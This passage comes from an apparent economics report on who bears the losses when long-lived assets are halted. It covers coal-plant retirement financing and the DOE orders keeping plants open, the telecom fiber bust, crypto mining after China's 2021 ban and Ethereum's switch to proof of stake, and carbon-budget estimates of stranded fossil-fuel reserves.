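The best reply is the argument made for South Carolina's Base Load Review Act, that a utility sure of recovering its money has less reason to keep an uneconomic plant going. Customers may save more from closure than they could gain from a disallowance. For example, retiring Campbell was expected to save Michigan customers nearly $600 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order* (2026).

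This reply justifies paying the utility enough to cooperate, which may be less than the full amount. A commission can exclude imprudent spending from the bonds, but it must do so before the financing order becomes final. Customers can also lose a refund they have already won. In Louisiana, a settlement over the Dolet Hills coal plant promised $125 million to customers of the utility Cleco. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Dolet Hills settlement brings $125 million back to ratepayers* warns that Cleco might try to recover the refunds from customers through bonds for its closing costs.

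Another objection is that the charge binds future customers. A household that moves to the area in year fifteen helps pay for a plant that closed long before. Conventional repayment over 20 years would do the same at a higher cost, and faster repayment would raise bills steeply now. But a later commission could at least change the terms of conventional repayment. The problem grows if utilities use bonds often. RMI's *Securitization* notes that utilities used the same method after Winter Storm Uri to recover billions of dollars of fuel costs, which customers will be repaying long after using the fuel.

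### The federal orders to keep coal plants open

Since 2025 the federal government has stopped some coal plants from closing on schedule. Consumers Energy planned to retire its Campbell plant on May 31, 2025, but eight days earlier the US Energy Department used emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order the company to keep it available for 90 days. The department has renewed the order repeatedly, and issued its seventh order on November 13, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

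CMS Energy reports that by June 30, 2026, complying with the orders had cost $259 million more than the $239 million the plant earned from the electricity market. That net cost is about $640,000 a day. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) justifies the latest order partly by saying it reduces energy costs. The extra supply may have lowered market prices somewhat, which the company's figure does not include, but customers would save money overall only if that reduction were worth more than $259 million.

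In August 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, agreed to let Consumers Energy spread these costs across the northern and central regions of the Midwest's power grid, which cover 11 states and one Canadian province. Customers in Wisconsin alone faced an estimated $117 million over several years, Kiefer (2026) reports in *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*. As of July 2026, FERC had not approved the details of how to collect the money.

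A federal appeals court then struck down the first Campbell order in September 2026. The ruling was unanimous, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, reports that the judges held that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute". But the first order accounts for only $42 million of the $259 million, and the department has issued another order since the ruling. Michigan's attorney general argues that if the orders are unlawful, charging customers for them is unlawful too. It is unclear who would pay in that case, since the government ordered Consumers Energy to run the plant.

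The Energy Department also kept Indiana's Culley plant open, although its owner, CenterPoint, had asked the department not to renew the order. CenterPoint called the plant "inefficient and increasingly unreliable", according to a Sierra Club statement in CleanTechnica's *In Court, Sierra Club & Earthjustice Argue Against the Illegal Coal Plant* (2026). In Washington State, an order covering a unit at the Centralia plant cost nearly $20 million over 90 days, though the unit produced no electricity. FERC still decided that utilities in the Northwest must pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*).

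As these orders show, a state can decide how customers will pay for a closed plant, but it can't promise when they will get most of the savings. Those savings come from no longer running the plant, and the federal government can delay them.

### Why the method needs captive customers

Bondholders accept a low interest rate because the utility is a local monopoly and its customers have almost no way to avoid the charge. Customers can use less power or install solar panels, but few can disconnect from the grid altogether. The bonds are therefore safe even though the closed plant earns nothing. If half the customers left, the true-up would double the charge for the rest, which would encourage more of them to leave.

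The state must also be able to make those customers pay for decades, and lenders must believe that it will keep that commitment. Power plants that sell only into competitive markets have no captive customers for a state to charge this way, and neither do owners of AI chips.

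## Who lost money on the fiber laid before 2001, and who got to use it?

The companies that laid long-distance fiber across the United States in the late 1990s had no captive customers. When prices collapsed after 2000, no commission could add the companies' costs to customers' bills, so many shareholders and lenders lost most of their money. Construction stopped because investors would no longer fund it, not because a government ordered a halt.

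### Why companies built too much

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed many of the legal barriers that had kept American telephone companies out of one another's markets, and new companies quickly entered. Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America* (2000) reported that 13 new carriers started up fiber networks in North America from 1997 through 1999. It also reported a forecast that long-distance carriers would lay more than four times as much fiber in 2000 as in 1997.

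The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* argues that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) caused the bust by crowding too many companies into the industry. That may explain why there were so many competitors, but not why investors financed them all. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) gives weight to technology as well as regulation, and notes that market forecasts had become highly uncertain and proved very inaccurate.

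The most damaging forecast was that Internet traffic would keep doubling every three or four months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed that it was doubling about once a year. *Internet growth* quotes a former FCC chairman, Reed Hundt, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. Traffic did grow that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) traces the later claims to a 1997 press release from WorldCom, which owned the large Internet carrier UUNet, and to a 1998 US Commerce Department report. Odlyzko (2010) found that UUNet's executives were mostly describing growth in their own network's capacity, not Internet traffic.

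Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every year. Odlyzko estimated that US Internet backbone traffic averaged about 300 gigabits a second in late 2002, which implies about 75 gigabits two years earlier if traffic doubled each year. If it had instead doubled every 100 days from late 1996 to late 2000, the US backbone would have carried only about 3 megabits a second in late 1996, roughly the capacity of 50 dial-up modems.

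Investors also applied the Internet's growth rate to the entire long-distance network, although the Internet used only a small part of it. The table starts with 100 units of capacity in use at the end of 1997 and applies the growth rates of the time:

| Use | End of 1997 | Annual growth | End of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45 | 40% | 173 |
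| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand roughly quadrupled over four years. In that time, carriers increased the length of long-distance fiber in the ground about fivefold, and better equipment increased the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold, so potential capacity grew about 500 times.

Most of that increase came from wavelength multiplexing, which sends many colors of light down one strand and uses each color as a separate channel. A strand with 80 channels of 10 gigabits a second can carry 800 gigabits a second, more than twice the average traffic of the US Internet backbone in late 2002. (One strand could not have carried all that traffic, because it was going to different cities.) A carrier and all its rivals could now expand capacity by changing the equipment at the ends of their cables and along the routes.

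### Suppliers that lent to their own customers

Equipment makers kept the boom going by lending carriers the money to buy their products, a practice known as vendor financing. Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make. The supplier reports a $100 million sale and a $40 million profit before it has received any cash. If the carrier then fails and the supplier recovers 17 cents on the dollar, it has spent $60 million and received $17 million. It has also lost a customer, and the failed carrier's equipment may be resold in competition with the supplier's new products.

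By 2000 Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had committed about $8 billion to such loans and guarantees. One agreement allowed Winstar, which sold broadband to businesses, to borrow up to $2 billion. Winstar's shares were worth more than $4.4 billion at their peak in 2000. The company went bankrupt in April 2001, and another telephone company bought most of its assets for $42.5 million. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment well before it needed any. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the bankruptcy, so that the money could go to Winstar's creditors in general.

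The suppliers' largest losses probably came from the collapse in orders. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telephone and data services was still rising, and that the real crash was among suppliers. The market value of Nortel, Lucent's Canadian rival, fell from about C$398 billion in September 2000 to less than C$5 billion two years later. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

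### How much of the fiber was dark?

Dark fiber is installed fiber that isn't connected to the equipment needed to send light through it. Newspapers and analysts often said that only 3 to 5 percent of American fiber was in use, but these figures measured different things. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) traces the 3 percent to a Merrill Lynch report, where it was average traffic as a share of the capacity that carriers had already switched on. The same report estimated that 35 percent of the strands were lit. A June 2001 Deseret News article said that only 5 percent of fiber in the ground was active, without giving a source.

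Suppose a cable has 100 strands and its owner has lit ten of them. Each lit strand has room for 80 channels, of which eight are switched on, and average traffic fills a tenth of the capacity of those eight. The same cable is then 10 percent used if measured by strands lit, 1 percent if measured by potential channels switched on, and 0.1 percent if measured by potential capacity carrying data.

| Estimate | What it measured |
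|---|---|
| 3% (Merrill Lynch, 2001) | Average traffic as a share of switched-on capacity |
| 35% (Merrill Lynch, 2001) | Strands that were lit |
| 5–15% (the analyst Shing Yin, about 2002) | Traffic as a share of fully equipped Internet backbone capacity |
| 10% (the research firm TeleGeography, about 2002) | Strands that were lit |
| 1% (implied by TeleGeography's figures) | Channels switched on, as a share of all that the strands could carry |

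Merrill Lynch's and TeleGeography's estimates of how many strands were lit differ widely, perhaps because carriers kept the information secret and analysts had to piece it together.

Some idle capacity is normal because carriers build for peak traffic. Average use had historically been only about 15 percent. The fiber maker OFS Fitel argued in 2002 that a shortage was coming. It assumed that peak use was ten times Merrill Lynch's newer estimate of average use, 10.7 percent, which put the peak at 107 percent of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought that peaks were only five or six times the average, or 54 to 64 percent of capacity, below the 70 percent at which planners usually add more. The industry's trade association predicted that some people would "pick up the phone and not get dial tone", but the shortage never came.

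Dark strands are also a poor measure of wasted money. Digging trenches and acquiring rights of way costs far more than the glass, so it makes sense for a carrier that has opened a trench to lay a cable with up to 432 strands and leave most of them unused until later. More money was wasted when several companies dug trenches along the same routes.

### Who bore the losses

Carriers with similar networks and low running costs had a strong incentive to undercut one another. The Deseret News reported that a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by mid-2001, a fall of 85 percent. A carrier that had borrowed expecting 1999 prices could sell twice as much capacity and still be unable to pay its lenders.

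Shareholders lost first. In October 2002, FCC chairman Michael Powell put the loss of market value at a reported $2 trillion and the job losses at nearly 500,000 (*Remarks of Michael K. Powell*, 2002). Companies around the world had spent much less than that, about $35 billion, on fiber networks in the two years to mid-2001. Much of the $2 trillion was a rise in share prices that later reversed, and people who sold near the peak kept their gains.

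Bondholders' losses are easier to measure. *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003) reports that telecom companies, including cable television firms, defaulted on about $50 billion of bonds in 2002. Just after default, those bonds were worth an average of 16.6 cents on the dollar, a loss of about $42 billion. The paper's figures imply that other companies' defaulted bonds were worth about 35 cents on the dollar.

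WorldCom, which had inflated its profits through accounting fraud, made up more than half of the telecom total. Its bonds fell to between 12 and 14 cents on the dollar. But prices just after a default can be too low, and most WorldCom bondholders eventually received about 36 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares. Investors who sold in the panic missed that recovery, which went to the buyers.

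Banks generally did better because they were more likely to hold collateral. Defaulted bank loans across all industries were worth about 52 cents on the dollar in 2002. Altman and Bana give a similar figure for secured bonds and 22 cents for ordinary unsecured bonds. But a telecom lender's collateral was worth less than most because so many other networks were for sale. Investment Executive's *Recovery rates for defaulted corporate bonds bounce back in 2003* reports that the rating agency Moody's found the lowest recoveries in telecom and steel and the highest among utilities, whose customers usually have no other supplier.

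### Global Crossing, from $7 billion to $250 million

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built undersea cables and later land networks that linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries. Odlyzko (2023), who advised on some of the lawsuits after the crash, says that its business plan correctly assumed traffic would double each year. The plan also assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits, but they did not. Global Crossing failed partly because investors who believed the myth about traffic growth had funded some of those competitors.

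In 2001 Global Crossing said its plans were fully funded and it had recovered more than half of its construction costs through sales contracts. But some of its sales were exchanges of capacity with other carriers, which brought in little net cash. It filed for bankruptcy on January 28, 2002.

Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, immediately offered $750 million for 79 percent of the company. The creditors turned this down and looked for a better price. In August they accepted $250 million from the same buyers for a smaller majority stake, because demand for fiber had slumped, the Taipei Times (2002) reported. Hutchison later dropped out. The construction cost, peak value and debt in this table come from Lightwave (2002):

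| Global Crossing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Peak stock-market value | about $48 billion |
| Debt | $12.4 billion |
| Cost of building the network | $7 billion |
| Value of all the new shares at the January 2002 offer | $949 million |
| Value of all the new shares at the final price | $407 million |

Global Crossing's implied value fell by 57 percent while its creditors held out, although they could not have known how far prices would fall. Later, in October 2002, White urged everyone in the industry to accept losses quickly.

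According to ST Telemedia, the final terms gave it 61.5 percent of the shares and the creditors 38.5 percent. The old shareholders got no part of the new company, a condition Light Reading had reported when the first offer was announced. ST Telemedia also bought $200 million of new secured notes, and the creditors received that cash, according to Converge Digest's *Global Crossing Emerges From Chapter 11* (2003). At the price ST Telemedia paid, the creditors' shares were worth about $157 million. Together with the $200 million, this gave them about 3 cents for each dollar of debt. Another $300 million from the company's own cash would have raised that to only about 5 cents.

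ST Telemedia thus paid $450 million for control of a network that had cost $7 billion to build. Global Crossing still lost $141 million on revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2009, six years after shedding most of its debt. The American carrier Level 3 bought the company in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt, less than half the network's construction cost.

Fiber inside cities held its value better. Metromedia Fiber Network, which leased dark fiber to businesses and other carriers, went bankrupt in 2002 and emerged the next year as AboveNet. By 2011 it had revenue of $472 million, and in 2012 the fiber company Zayo bought it for $2.2 billion. The glut was mainly on long-distance routes, and connections from those routes to office buildings remained scarce.

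### How long did the fiber stay dark?

Companies that bought networks out of bankruptcy had little of the old debt to repay, so they could lease capacity cheaply to growing Internet companies. In 2005 Google advertised for someone to negotiate dark fiber contracts for its own global network.

People often say the surplus took at least a decade to use up, and a rough calculation gives a similar answer. If potential capacity grew 500-fold and demand grew fourfold between 1997 and 2001, the ratio of capacity to demand rose 125-fold. Demand would close that gap in seven years if it doubled every year, or in twelve if it grew 50 percent a year, as Merrill Lynch expected in 2002. But this assumes that every strand was equally useful and that carriers would fill the old ones before laying more.

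Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that much of the fiber laid around 2000 was never used because better fiber came on the market. Carriers did use the empty conduits, the pipes that hold the cables. They had commonly buried four and pulled fiber through only one, so they could later push new fiber through the others without digging. The evidence for this is thin, and Odlyzko says he would like to see real data, even from one large carrier.

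Network engineers in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* gave mixed accounts of whether the old fiber was still useful. One knew of a large city-owned network that was abandoning its old fiber to install better glass. Another said strands unsuited to the fastest long-distance systems might still work well within a city. A third thought most of the long-distance fiber was a standard type that should still be usable.

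Some cables became obsolete while still in use. In 2002 operators shut down the first transatlantic fiber cable, opened in 1988, because its entire capacity was about 6 percent that of a single channel on the newest cables. A telephone company planner quoted by Hardy expected to move to new strands before filling the ones he had just lit, because new technology would make that cheaper.

### Was the bust good for society?

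Many people conclude that investors lost their money but society gained a network. White compares the fiber glut to the overbuilt American railroads, whose routes are still central to freight traffic. He also explains that bankruptcy helped customers because owners who have written off what a network cost can set prices closer to the small cost of carrying more traffic, so people use it more.

This is a good argument for writing off the loss and keeping the network running, but it doesn't show that building so much was worthwhile. Part of what later users gained was what lenders and shareholders had lost. When a network that cost $7 billion sells for a few hundred million, the new owner and its customers benefit at the old investors' expense. Society as a whole gains only from the additional use that lower prices make possible.

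Fiber laid before 2001 should be compared with fiber laid later. At an interest rate of 8 percent, $1 billion spent on a cable in 2000 is equivalent to $1.7 billion in 2007. If nobody needed the cable until 2007, waiting would have been cheaper unless construction costs rose by more than 70 percent, and the later cable would have had better glass. Where only the conduit proved useful, the money spent on the original strands was wasted.

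According to Noam (2006), network companies also cut their investment by half, the equipment industry collapsed and telecom research withered. Unlike the cables, the lost jobs and research did not pass to new owners.

On the other hand, cheap capacity arrived years earlier than cautious companies would have supplied it, which let people try services that might have looked too expensive at 1999 prices. Video websites are a plausible example. That benefit could be large, but it is hard to separate from the effect of better equipment, which would have made capacity cheaper anyway. Many users clearly benefited from the bust, but it remains unproven that society did overall.

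Those users also benefited because no government had ordered the halt. The investors therefore had no order to challenge and nobody to claim compensation from, but the fiber stayed legal to own and operate. A new owner could leave a strand dark at little cost and light it as soon as a customer appeared, because buried glass and empty conduits wear out far more slowly than AI chips become obsolete. A government ban on operating the networks would also have destroyed most of the fiber's remaining value.

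## What became of mining hardware after China's ban and Ethereum's switch?

In 2021 China banned cryptocurrency mining, an industry that runs warehouses full of computers to earn digital coins. Unlike the owners of buried fiber cables, miners could ship their machines abroad. A year later Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, changed its software so that nobody could mine it anywhere, but most of its miners owned chips with other uses.

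A cryptocurrency is digital money whose transactions are recorded in a shared ledger that no single company controls. In Bitcoin's system, miners use computers to compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger and earns new coins. A machine that makes more guesses per second is more likely to win, so miners buy fast chips and look for cheap electricity.

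Bitcoin miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that efficiently make the guesses mining requires but are useless for almost anything else. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics processing units (GPUs), which also run video games and AI software.

### China's ban

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. China had 46 percent of the world's Bitcoin computing power before the crackdown, according to Fortune (2021). Fortune also reports that the national planning agency asked local officials to call in miners' loans and end their tax breaks. Nearly 90 percent of the Chinese industry was in four provinces with plentiful energy, and authorities in all four had issued orders against mining by June 18.

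*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) estimates that Bitcoin's worldwide computing power fell 38 percent that June. It reached its low on June 27, at 57 quintillion guesses a second, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). By December 21 the rate was 194 quintillion, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record. The June low was 70 percent below the December figure, a gap larger than China's entire share, but estimates for a single day are unreliable because they depend on how quickly miners happen to solve the puzzles.

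The recovery was fast partly because the ban made mining more profitable everywhere else. Bitcoin issues roughly the same number of new coins each day regardless of how many machines are mining. If 38 percent of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine earns about 61 percent more coins until other machines replace the lost capacity.

The table shows where Bitcoin was mined after the ban. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are from Cambridge. The latest are from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), written for Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners.

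| Share of Bitcoin's computing power | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| China | 0% reported | 21% | 12% |
| Kazakhstan | 18% | 13% | about 2% |
| Russia | 11% | 5% | 17% |

The United States had held only 11 percent in January 2021. Kazakhstan was initially popular with miners leaving China, but it soon had power shortages, raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered operations. A miner who had shipped machines there in 2021 might have had to move them again within a year.

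*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) uses customs records to track the equipment. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose 30 percent relative to its exports of similar products. The additional exports went mainly to the United States. A peer-reviewed study that located 112 operating mining sites in the United States, *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, also attributes the industry's rapid growth there in 2021 and 2022 to migration from China.

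But many of the machines that arrived in America may have been new. China is the main manufacturer of mining equipment, and US imports from other countries rose too. George and colleagues think growing American demand explains the imports better than Chinese miners disposing of idle machines. The rebound in Bitcoin's computing power therefore doesn't prove that the Chinese owners recovered their investment.

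George and colleagues also estimated how much relocation offset the ban's effect on electricity use. Monthly consumption fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 in each of five American mining states, so the American increase offset 31 percent of the Chinese decrease. The true figure could be higher because this calculation leaves out Kazakhstan and every other country, although the study found no significant rise in electricity use in the other mining countries it examined.

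### The mining that stayed in China

China's reported share of world mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 percent in September. Miners could hardly have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by their internet addresses, thinks many had kept operating and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. The reported zero was therefore probably wrong, and some of the mining that seemed to move abroad that summer may never have left. Proxy use would also explain why Germany and Ireland appeared to have sizable mining industries that nobody could find.

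Mining has continued in China since the ban. A Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025) describes new projects in Xinjiang, a western region that produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere. Some local governments had also built more data centers than they needed. Making and selling mining machines remains legal in China. Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue there in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024.

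By mid-2026 miners in China were making about 115 quintillion guesses a second, up from probably around 90 quintillion before the ban. By this measure the illegal industry is larger than the legal one was, but it may well use less power, because newer chips make more guesses with the same electricity.

China does not appear to have compensated the miners. Its courts have also refused to enforce some private mining contracts. In a case described by China Justice Observer, a plaintiff sought 278.16 bitcoins in unpaid proceeds, plus damages because the defendant had kept the mining machines after the contract ended. A Beijing court dismissed the claim, holding that the contract was invalid because mining wasted energy and harmed the public interest. The owners therefore bore the cost of moving their machines, the income lost while they were idle, and any fall in their resale value.

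### Ethereum's switch

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system called proof of stake. Its software now randomly selects someone who has deposited coins to add the next batch of transactions, favoring larger deposits, so fast chips no longer help. The change was foreseeable, because Ethereum's founder had planned it since the launch in 2015 and developers had been running a test version since 2020.

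About 20 million GPUs were mining Ethereum before the switch, according to the blog post *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). That number is plausible because the network was making 871 trillion guesses a second the day before the switch (De Vries, *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, 2022), or about 44 million for each of 20 million cards. The best gaming cards could make 132 million, but many miners had older or cheaper ones. Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* valued the GPUs at $7.19 billion, which comes to about $360 a card.

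Resale prices fell well before Ethereum's switch. Harper found that three popular Nvidia cards lost 60 or 61 percent of their value between August 2021 and August 2022. Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’* reports that one Shanghai seller's price for an RTX 3080 dropped from about 8,000 yuan to 5,000 in the three months around the switch. Cryptocurrency prices had also crashed, so the switch was only one cause. But card prices kept falling that summer even when income from mining Ethereum recovered, which suggests that owners were selling ahead of the switch. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* reports that miners had mostly stopped buying cards and that some were selling theirs.

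Owners who kept their GPUs could mine smaller cryptocurrencies. George and colleagues calculate that these coins almost immediately gained computing power equal to about 30 percent of Ethereum's. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes Litecoin and Dogecoin, which people mine mainly with ASICs. Without those two coins, it falls to 22 percent. De Vries estimates that just two coins, Ethereum Classic and a spinoff called EthereumPoW, together had a quarter of Ethereum's former computing power in the days after the switch and a fifth a month later.

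These coins paid far too little to support so many machines. Ethereum had paid miners about $22.1 million a day, while Ethereum Classic paid about $0.5 million. The next table uses these figures to estimate what one top gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti, could earn with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It assumes Ethereum Classic's miners were making at least 140 trillion guesses a second, the amount George and colleagues say the network gained.

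| Per card, per day | Ethereum, before the switch | Ethereum Classic, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $3.35 | $0.47 at most |
| Electricity | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| Profit or loss | $2.52 | –$0.36 or worse |

Even ignoring the price of the card, a miner using it lost money every hour unless electricity cost less than 6 cents. Many gave up quickly. CryptoSlate's *Miners flee PoW tokens as token prices tank, GPU value flounders* describes miners leaving the smaller coins as they lost value.

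Nobody knows how many of the GPUs went to AI or other computing because, as De Vries points out, former mining cards can't be traced to their new owners. Harper expected about 16 percent to mine other coins and thought industrial miners might use some of the rest for high-performance computing, while small owners would sell or scrap theirs. Most were probably gaming cards, which have less memory than the chips in AI data centers and are harder to link together, so gamers were the more natural buyers.

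Electricity data are a poor guide to how many machines shut down. George and colleagues estimate that American electricity use dropped by between 6.8 and 16.6 gigawatts when Ethereum switched, but De Vries calculates that Ethereum miners worldwide could not have afforded to use more than about 9.2 gigawatts. The higher estimate therefore cannot reflect mining alone, and even the lower one would put nearly three-quarters of that worldwide maximum in the United States.

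### What advance notice was worth

China's miners had almost no warning of the national ban. Inner Mongolia had published draft rules against new mining projects in February 2021, but George and colleagues found no increase in equipment exports before the ban. Ethereum's miners had years to prepare for the switch. At the income shown above, each additional year of mining was worth about $920 to the owner of a top card.

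People who had bought GPUs at the peak lost money despite having advance notice of Ethereum's switch. Buyers paid less for the cards as the switch approached, so owners took a loss whether they sold early or waited. Cao quotes a merchant whose customer paid 9,400 yuan for a card in late 2021 and could later sell it for less than half that.

Advance notice of Ethereum's switch may have been more useful in discouraging new investment. In November 2021 Jasminer released an ASIC for mining Ethereum that used far less electricity than a GPU. De Vries suspects that few miners bought it, because they had less than a year to use it and could do little with it afterwards.

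### Loans secured by mining machines

Some miners had borrowed against their machines, and several of them defaulted when cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022. The machines were weak collateral because coin prices affect both the borrower's income and the value of the machine. An ASIC is especially risky for a lender because only other miners would buy one, and they are short of money at the same time.

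Suppose a lender advances $60 million against machines worth $100 million. If their resale price falls 60 percent, as it did for gaming cards, the lender can seize and sell them for $40 million, recovering 67 cents on the dollar before costs. If the price falls 80 percent, the lender recovers 33 cents. A loan that seemed to have a comfortable margin can do worse than the average project loan, on which lenders recover 80 percent.

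The lender could instead run the machines until prices improved, but sites with enough electricity were scarce. De Vries cites a report that between 250,000 and 500,000 new Bitcoin machines were sitting unused in 2022 because there was nowhere to install them. Some Bitcoin miners reportedly moved into space that Ethereum miners had left.

Sites with power were scarce, which gave their owners an advantage over companies that owned only machines. When the Texas miner Rhodium went bankrupt, Whinstone, its landlord and electricity supplier, bought nearly all its assets. Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations* (2025) gives the price as $185 million, but not the share paid for the machines.

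### Core Scientific and the value of a power connection

Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. AI companies soon wanted its large, grid-connected sites. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) lists it among several miners that have signed multibillion-dollar agreements to provide AI data centers.

Other miners have made the same change. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and that some expect to earn most of their 2026 revenue outside mining. Bitcoin's price had fallen by about half from its October 2025 peak, and miners were switching off older machines that no longer covered their running costs. Investors seem to value the sites more than the mining. In early 2026, shares in a group of mining companies rose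 56 percent while bitcoin fell 17 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.

The $70 billion is revenue customers have agreed to pay, not profit, and the miners must first spend heavily on construction. Many mining machines sit in simple containers that operators can move quickly, whereas AI chips need advanced cooling and fast fiber connections. A miner that converts a site may therefore keep little more than the land and the grid connection. Those are valuable because AI companies are short of power. If AI companies stopped expanding, the miners would have to find another large customer or go back to mining.

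## How does climate finance estimate losses before a halt happens?

The price of graphics cards fell before Ethereum's switch because buyers and sellers expected it. Owners of coal, oil and gas may face a similar early fall in value on a much larger scale. Governments have promised to limit global warming, which would mean leaving much of the world's fossil fuel in the ground, but they have not yet imposed most of the restrictions this would require. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate in advance how much the restrictions would cost investors, and which investors would bear the losses.

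### Unburnable carbon

Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people emit over time. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before it will probably exceed the limit.

*Unburnable Carbon* (2011), by Carbon Tracker, a nonprofit that studies climate risk in financial markets, compared the world's carbon budget with the fossil fuel that companies and governments already own. The Potsdam Institute, a German climate research center, had calculated that the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 and keep an 80 percent chance of staying below 2°C of warming. The world emitted 321 billion tonnes in the first decade, which left 565 billion. Burning all proven reserves, meaning fuel that owners are about 90 percent certain to extract, would release 2,795 billion tonnes, so only about a fifth of the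 reserves could be burned by 2050 without exceeding the budget.

The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held reserves that would emit 745 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if burned. If the emissions limit applied equally to every owner, they could use only enough to emit 149 billion tonnes. Investors who valued the companies as if they would sell all their reserves were paying too much, and Carbon Tracker called the excess a "carbon bubble".

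A limit would not affect all fuels equally. *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) used a larger budget of 1,100 billion tonnes, which gave an even chance of staying below 2°C, and modeled which reserves it would make most economic sense to leave unused. PRI, an investor network, summarizes the result as leaving a third of oil, half of gas and more than 80 percent of coal reserves unused until at least 2050. Capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and factories changed these shares only modestly, because the technology was expensive and the model limited how fast companies could build it.

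*Unburnable Carbon 2013* (Leaton, Ranger and colleagues, 2013) updated Carbon Tracker's budget by assuming deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases. The table compares these estimates with a recent one from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group. The ratio in the last row uses the 2013 reserves estimate of 2,860 billion tonnes.

| Estimate | Remaining budget for 2°C, in billion tonnes | Reserves as a multiple of the budget |
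|---|---|---|
| Carbon Tracker, 2011 | 565 | 4.9 |
| Leaton and colleagues, 2013 | 900 | 3.2 |
| McGlade and Ekins, 2015 | 1,100 | about 3 |
| Global Carbon Project, January 2026 | 1,055 | 2.7 |

The budget has hardly shrunk since 2015, although the world has emitted roughly 600 billion tonnes since 2011, because the older budgets covered emissions only until 2050 and scientists have revised their estimates. For the stricter limit of 1.5°C, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at 130 billion, the same as a year earlier, because a new assessment of past warming offset a year's emissions. Since these estimates differ and are revised, investors would not know exactly when the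 limit would bind even if governments kept their promises.

### From tonnes of carbon to owners

The amount of unburnable carbon is a poor guide to financial losses because, if demand falls, a low-cost oil field in Saudi Arabia may stay profitable while an expensive one in Canada closes. Mercure and colleagues (2018) therefore simulated energy use, the world economy and the climate together. They compared the fuel sales that investors seemed to expect, based on an International Energy Agency forecast, with two alternatives. In one, solar power, electric cars and other new technologies kept spreading without new climate policies. In the other, governments also adopted policies that gave a 75 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The team ran each alternative with and without a "sell-out", in which low-cost producers keep up their output as demand falls, taking sales from other producers.

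The largest loss came from combining the 2°C policies with a sell-out. Owners would lose $12 trillion by 2035, or $4 trillion in present value at a 10 percent discount rate. If investors already expected the new technologies to spread, the loss would be $9 trillion, or $3 trillion in present value. Across all the combinations, the present value of the loss ranged from $1 trillion to $4 trillion. Some of the loss would occur without any new policy, because demand was already weakening.

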